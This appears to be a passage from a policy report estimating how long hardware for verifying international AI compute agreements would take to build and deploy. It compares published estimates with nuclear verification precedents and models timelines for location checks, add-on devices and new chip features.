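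IFP proposes an AI Verification Consortium, led jointly by industry and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The consortium would decide what AI companies and governments need to verify and by when, then fund teams to build the tools and give them hardware to experiment on. One advanced AI server can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars and a full rack more than $3 million, so IFP expects an ideal test cluster to cost tens of millions. Researchers need to be able to open and break this equipment, which a commercial cloud company is unlikely to allow.

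IFP also wants a competition in which each team receives a small cluster, typically drawing less than one megawatt, and signs mock agreements with the other teams about how to use it. Teams would win prizes for breaking an agreement without being caught or for proving that another team had broken one. The competition would test the monitoring more severely than the 2009 Norwegian-British exercise, in which the inspectors did not authenticate the equipment.

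The consortium would then coordinate the construction of a fully verifiable data centre to test whether the separate devices work together on advanced AI jobs at an acceptable cost. IFP expects this to take a series of pilot projects and wants intelligence agencies to look for ways around the monitoring. It also recommends that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, fund complete prototypes, as its predecessor did for nuclear test detection under Project Vela. If governments needed a reliable agreement before this work was finished, IFP thinks they would probably have to use intrusive measures such as large-scale inspections or shutting down data centres.

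## What nuclear timelines predict for AI hardware

Several researchers have estimated how soon verification hardware for AI could be ready, with estimates ranging from "a few years" to 12 years. The estimates differ partly because the researchers count different stages of development.

### The published estimates

*Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a study from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, estimates that leading chip firms could protect AI chips adequately against tampering after 18 months to four years of technical work, counting only the engineering. Ansari attributes a further four years for wide deployment to the same study and puts the total at 6 to 8 years or more.

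*Can Hardware Save Us from Software?*, a blog post from Forecasting AI Futures, interprets the CNAS study's four to eight years as the time needed to develop fully tamper-proof chips, before any deployment. It subtracts a year for recent progress and adds three to five years for replacing the chips in major data centres, which gives 6 to 12 years from early 2026. If the eight years already include deployment, as Ansari's reading suggests, the post counts deployment twice. It estimates three to eight years for tamper-evident devices fitted to existing chips.

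Scher and Thiergart estimate that a FlexHEG, the guarantee processor in a sealed enclosure, would take two to five years to design and implement, and that location checks by timed signal would take two to four. They expect a simpler device beside the chip that only checks location to take one or two years to develop and another year to manufacture and install. They call these quick estimates and have low confidence in most of them. The estimates assume that governments worldwide act with the urgency the United States showed after the attacks of 11 September 2001.

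*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) says that states could verify rules on data-centre computing "within a few years" if they made a serious effort. Its summary table assumes five years of such effort. The plan relies on add-on hardware and a data centre that both sides have checked, so states wouldn't have to wait for new accelerators.

Petrie and Aarne base part of their range for built-in equipment on measurements. Their estimate of how long new chips take to displace old ones comes from Epoch AI's data on how quickly each Nvidia generation overtook the previous ones. Their figure for design time is a rough guess, because Nvidia doesn't publish its engineering timelines.

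| Estimate | Years | What it counts | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 1.5–4 | Engineering by chip firms | Judgement |
| Ansari, relaying CNAS | 6–8 or more | Engineering and wide deployment | Judgement |
| Scher and Thiergart, FlexHEG | 2–5 | Design and implementation | Judgement, with low confidence |
| Harack and colleagues | "A few", with 5 in the summary table | Serious effort until data-centre rules can be verified | Judgement |
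| Petrie and Aarne, built-in equipment | 3.7–7.9 | Start of the vendor's work until old chips no longer matter for advanced AI | Data for replacement, a guess for design |
| Forecasting AI Futures, tamper-proof chips | 6–12 | Early 2026 until major data centres have replaced their chips | One blogger's judgement |

These estimates are not independent, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Onni Aarne co-wrote the CNAS study and the report with Petrie, and Aarne and Aaron Scher both co-wrote the study by Harack and colleagues.

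Most of the estimates also leave out the time a rival state needs to accept the hardware. Scher and Thiergart come closest to including it. They think chips with better security would take at least two years, including the time to test them extensively and to build enough mutual trust that nobody has planted a backdoor.

In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart published an estimate that location checks would take two to four years. Nvidia's release of Fleet Intelligence to all customers 18 months later is only a partial test of that estimate, because they meant a check that could withstand a state with physical access to the chips, which Nvidia has not claimed to offer.

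### What the nuclear record can measure

People planning a project tend to imagine it going well, so forecasters often start from how long similar projects took. They choose a group of past projects, including failures, and measure the time each took between the same two events. Then they adjust for how the new project differs.

Prototype development times are known for five nuclear information barriers: ten months, 18 months, two years, three years and eight years. The average is about three years. None of the five was ever used in a real inspection, so their full development times are unknown.

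Medical researchers face the same problem when a trial ends while some patients are still alive. They can't treat the last day of the trial as the day those patients died, but they do know that each survived at least that long. A similar calculation gives a rough minimum for the nuclear devices. Suppose that first use comes after an average of *μ* years of work and is equally likely at any time. The chance of seeing no first use in *T* years of work is then

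*P* = e^(−*T*/*μ*).

The five projects' durations add up to about 15.3 years. If projects took an average of 5.1 years to reach an inspection, there would be only a 5 per cent chance that none of the five reached one in that time. Under these assumptions, the average is therefore probably longer than five years.

The assumptions are generous. Some of the same people worked on several of the devices, so the five projects weren't independent trials. More importantly, governments stopped most of the work before any treaty provided for using a device, so better engineering wouldn't have led to a first inspection.

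The missing treaties also distort the record because a project without a deadline can take longer than necessary, as the AVNG probably did. The record understates the time to first use because it leaves out unfinished stages, but it probably overstates the engineering time an urgent project would need. Nobody can tell how far these errors offset each other without knowing how large each is.

People also tend to remember the successes. In the Center for Humane Technology's *We Need AI Treaties. This is How We Get Them*, Tim Fist of the Institute for Progress describes CargoScan, an X-ray machine that inspectors used on rail cars leaving a Soviet missile factory. It measured a missile's diameter without revealing more sensitive parts of the design, and Fist credits it with making the INF Treaty possible. CargoScan is a good precedent for instruments that measure one simple thing, but a less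 useful one for an accelerator. A list of precedents that included CargoScan but not the AVNG would make verification look too easy.

A separate benchmark for each stage is more useful. Chip projects are the best guide to the time from design to shipment, and sales data are the best guide to coverage. The nuclear projects are still the closest precedent for acceptance by a rival state, though a poor one.

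### Reasons to expect faster progress

The AVNG's builders had to invent their information barrier, whereas chip vendors already sell many of the parts that a governance feature needs. CNAS finds most of the required functions on chips from AMD, Apple, Intel and Nvidia. Google uses such functions to check remotely that nobody has compromised the chips in its data centres. *Chip Traceability Viewpoint* (Andersen, Eilertson and colleagues, 2026), a presentation by engineers from Google, Microsoft and other companies, reports that cloud providers already deploy secure hardware at scale.

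This saves less time than it appears to, because the 18 months to four years in CNAS's estimate are mainly for protecting these functions against attackers with physical access.

Chip companies also have far more engineers and money than the nuclear projects had, but they spend very little on verification. According to Forecasting AI Futures, FlexHEG projects received about $4 million in November 2024, roughly what Nvidia spends on research and development in three hours. The blog found no active FlexHEG project when it made its estimate and concluded that progress had stalled, although Amodo Design and others have continued related work.

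Yearly releases and software updates let a vendor start with a weak version of a governance feature and improve it. CNAS proposes starting with firmware licences on exported chips, then making chips tamper-evident, and later working towards tamper-proof ones. It adds that governments wouldn't have to use the features as soon as they were installed. Chips with these features could therefore become common while diplomats were still negotiating.

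The vendor risks installing the wrong feature. If negotiators settle the detailed requirements only after seeing a prototype, as they did in the Trilateral Initiative, the vendor may have to wait for another design freeze, and the chips it has already sold may not meet the requirements.

### Reasons to expect slower progress

The IAEA never authenticated even the AVNG, which the two sides designed together for a single task. An accelerator is much harder to check. In *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing*, Ilhan, Withers and colleagues (2026) surveyed ways to confirm that a chip contains only what its design specifies. They found that no single technique gives enough protection, and they recommend several layers of defence from design to manufacturing. The two states would have to agree on each layer, although a small open block or an add-on device would give them less to examine.

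The host also keeps an accelerator for years and has its own technicians repair it, whereas a container reader is used for short periods and both sides can seal or guard it between measurements. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) lists protection against tampering by states, the variety of chip designs and the lead time for large-scale development as open problems. Tamper evidence helps only if inspectors can enter the data centre, and the two states would have to negotiate access.

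Vendors and governments may also refuse to take part. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) calls adoption a greater obstacle than technical feasibility, since it is unclear why leading AI nations would accept verification in their chips. As an incentive, CNAS suggests "advance export market commitments", in which the US government would promise chip firms future access to foreign markets if they built specified security features. This could work well for Nvidia, which has lost sales to export controls, but the US has no similar offer for Huawei.

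The size of the fleet is a weaker reason for pessimism, as long as customers keep buying new chips quickly at their own expense.

The arguments for speed and for delay are compatible because they mostly apply to different stages. Chip companies have shown that they can build, ship and update security functions quickly, but none of the commercial examples required a rival state to rely on them.

### Three timelines from January 2027

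The table applies these benchmarks to three cases: a software location check that an American agency uses to enforce export controls, and an add-on device and a new silicon feature that the United States and China use to verify an agreement with each other. All figures are in years, and the ranges for requirements and acceptance are mostly assumptions.

| Stage | Software location check | Add-on device | New silicon feature |
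|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Stated requirement | 0–1 | 0.5–2 | 1–3 |
| 2. Working prototype | 0 | 1–3 | 1.5–4 |
| 3. Acceptance | 0.5–1 | 1–3 | 1.5–5 |
| 4. First operational use | 0–0.5 | 0.5–1 | 1.25–3.25, including the wait for a freeze and shipment |
| 5. Sufficient coverage | 1–2 | 1–3 | 3–4 |
| **Total if stages overlap** | **1–2.5** | **3–9** | **About 6–11** |
| **Total if each stage waits for the last** | **1.5–4.5** | **4–12** | **About 8–19** |
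| 6. Repair, not in the totals | Weeks or months | Months to 2 years | Months in firmware, more than 4.5 years in silicon |

These totals apply only if somebody orders the hardware. Forecasting AI Futures gives about a 15 per cent chance that the United States and China will sign an AI treaty involving such hardware by 2030. If they don't, the add-on device and the silicon feature could go unused like the nuclear prototypes, even if the engineering succeeds.

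The location check would use Fleet Intelligence, which already works. Blackwell chips have had the necessary keys since they began shipping in volume around the end of 2024. Suppose Nvidia's fleet has grown as fast as the world's computing power, 2.6-fold a year, and that switching from older chips and installing new ones together caused a delay of about eight months. About 71 per cent of Nvidia's computing power could then attest by January 2027, and 90 per cent by early 2028. Because this share would grow while officials were still writing the rules and testing the tool, the longest delays are likely to come from the legal requirement and from owners who put off enrolling their chips.

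Engineers can begin a prototype of the add-on device before governments have finished writing the requirement, and the first site can start using the device while it is still being installed elsewhere. In the fastest case, the prototype, acceptance and installation take a year each. Acceptance could be that quick if both sides tested the design as it developed. It would take three years if they reviewed the device for 18 months, asked for changes and then reviewed the corrected version for another 18 months. More staff and factories could shorten the prototype and installation stages, so acceptance would probably take the longest in a well-funded project.

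In the fastest case, a new silicon feature would take five years and nine months: 18 months to develop, 15 months from design freeze to shipment, and three years to reach sufficient coverage. On that schedule, governments would have to negotiate the requirement while engineers were already designing the circuit. Reviewers would start at the design freeze, and the vendor would ship chips before the reviewers had finished.

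An 18-month review adds nothing to this total because it ends long before enough chips are in use. Acceptance would cause a delay only if it took more than four years and three months from the freeze. The slow end of the range is five years, but acceptance could take longer, since no nuclear information barrier has ever completed this stage.

Shipping chips before the review ends is risky. If the reviewers reject the circuit three months after the first chips ship, and the correction just misses a freeze, the corrected chips ship 26 months later and coverage has to start again. The total time then rises from less than six years to a little over eight. Coverage therefore determines how quickly the silicon feature can succeed, but the feature could take longer, or fail, if the reviewers don't accept the circuit.

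### If the fleet grows more slowly

The timelines for the location check and the silicon feature depend on rapid purchases of new chips. Petrie and Aarne doubt that current growth can continue beyond 2030, because AI would start to need a significant share of the world's electricity. A slowdown then would delay adoption of the silicon feature, which would first ship in late 2029 even in the fastest case.

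If growth fell to 1.2-fold a year by then, and owners retired a fifth of their old chips each year, coverage would take 5.7 years instead of three, and the fastest total would rise to about eight and a half years. For the location check, the same slowdown in January 2027 would extend the wait for 90 per cent coverage from about one year to 2.6 years, or to 5.8 years if owners retired no old chips.

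Slower growth in the number of chips would make the add-on device easier to deploy. If the number keeps growing 2.1-fold a year, a three-year installation programme ends with about nine times as many chips to monitor as it started with. At 1.2-fold growth, it ends with only 1.7 times as many. Installers could also fit the device to older chips without waiting for owners to replace them.

### What a crash programme could shorten

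With enough money and political pressure, governments could write the requirement in weeks and pay several teams to develop competing designs. If manufacturers also produced the add-on device while reviewers were testing it, the fastest case could take two years instead of three. Governments would risk discarding thousands of devices if the device failed review.

Governments could avoid most of the wait for the silicon feature to spread by requiring owners to switch off chips without it. Suppose engineers finish the circuit in one year, just before a freeze, and the first chips with it ship 15 months later. If owners switch off all the old chips a year after that, every chip still running has the feature three years and three months after the start. At current growth, and ignoring installation delays, the switch-off would remove 38 per cent of the world's computing power. The remaining computing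 power would be 1.6 times the world's total when the first equipped chips shipped. Switching off the old chips would be extremely expensive, but much less so than switching off the whole fleet.

Acceptance is harder to speed up with money. The Joint Verification Experiment shows that rival states can move quickly once their leaders decide to cooperate, but its scientists were measuring explosions with well-understood methods. Scher and Thiergart already assume extraordinary political will, so a crash programme probably wouldn't cut their estimates much further.

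### If chipmaking spreads

The United States and its allies can influence nearly all advanced AI chips because few companies make them. In the interview, Fist says Nvidia designs about 90 per cent of the world's AI chips and TSMC manufactures about 90 per cent of those. Epoch AI estimates a lower share for Nvidia, which suggests that design is already less concentrated, but Google and Amazon, which also design AI chips, are American too.

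Ansari expects this concentration to remain sufficient for hardware governance until about 2032 in a pessimistic scenario and 2036 in an optimistic one. These dates are based on judgements about how quickly China will build its own chip industry and how well developers will learn to train models across many small sites. Experts disagree about China's progress. Ansari cites one assessment that its chipmaking is generations behind in key areas and another that its newest chips are approaching recent Western designs.

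If work began in January 2027 and the stages overlapped, the silicon feature would reach sufficient coverage between late 2032 and early 2038. Even the fastest case would therefore finish around or after Ansari's pessimistic date. But a government most needs its influence over vendors before the chips ship, and they could ship by late 2029. Chips sold with the feature while production is concentrated would still have it after production spreads, although new chips from other makers could gradually reduce coverage.

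Training across many small sites may be a smaller threat to verification than Ansari's dates suggest. Harack and colleagues assume it will work almost as well as training in one place, and still expect verification to be possible within a few years. Inspectors would have to cover small data centres as well as large ones, which would require more devices and visits.

The spread of chipmaking would weaken the location check most, because a customer who disliked American tracking could buy chips elsewhere. Each new maker would also add a design to review and a schedule to meet for the silicon feature. An add-on device could work with chips from several makers, though engineers might need a different version for each kind of network connection.
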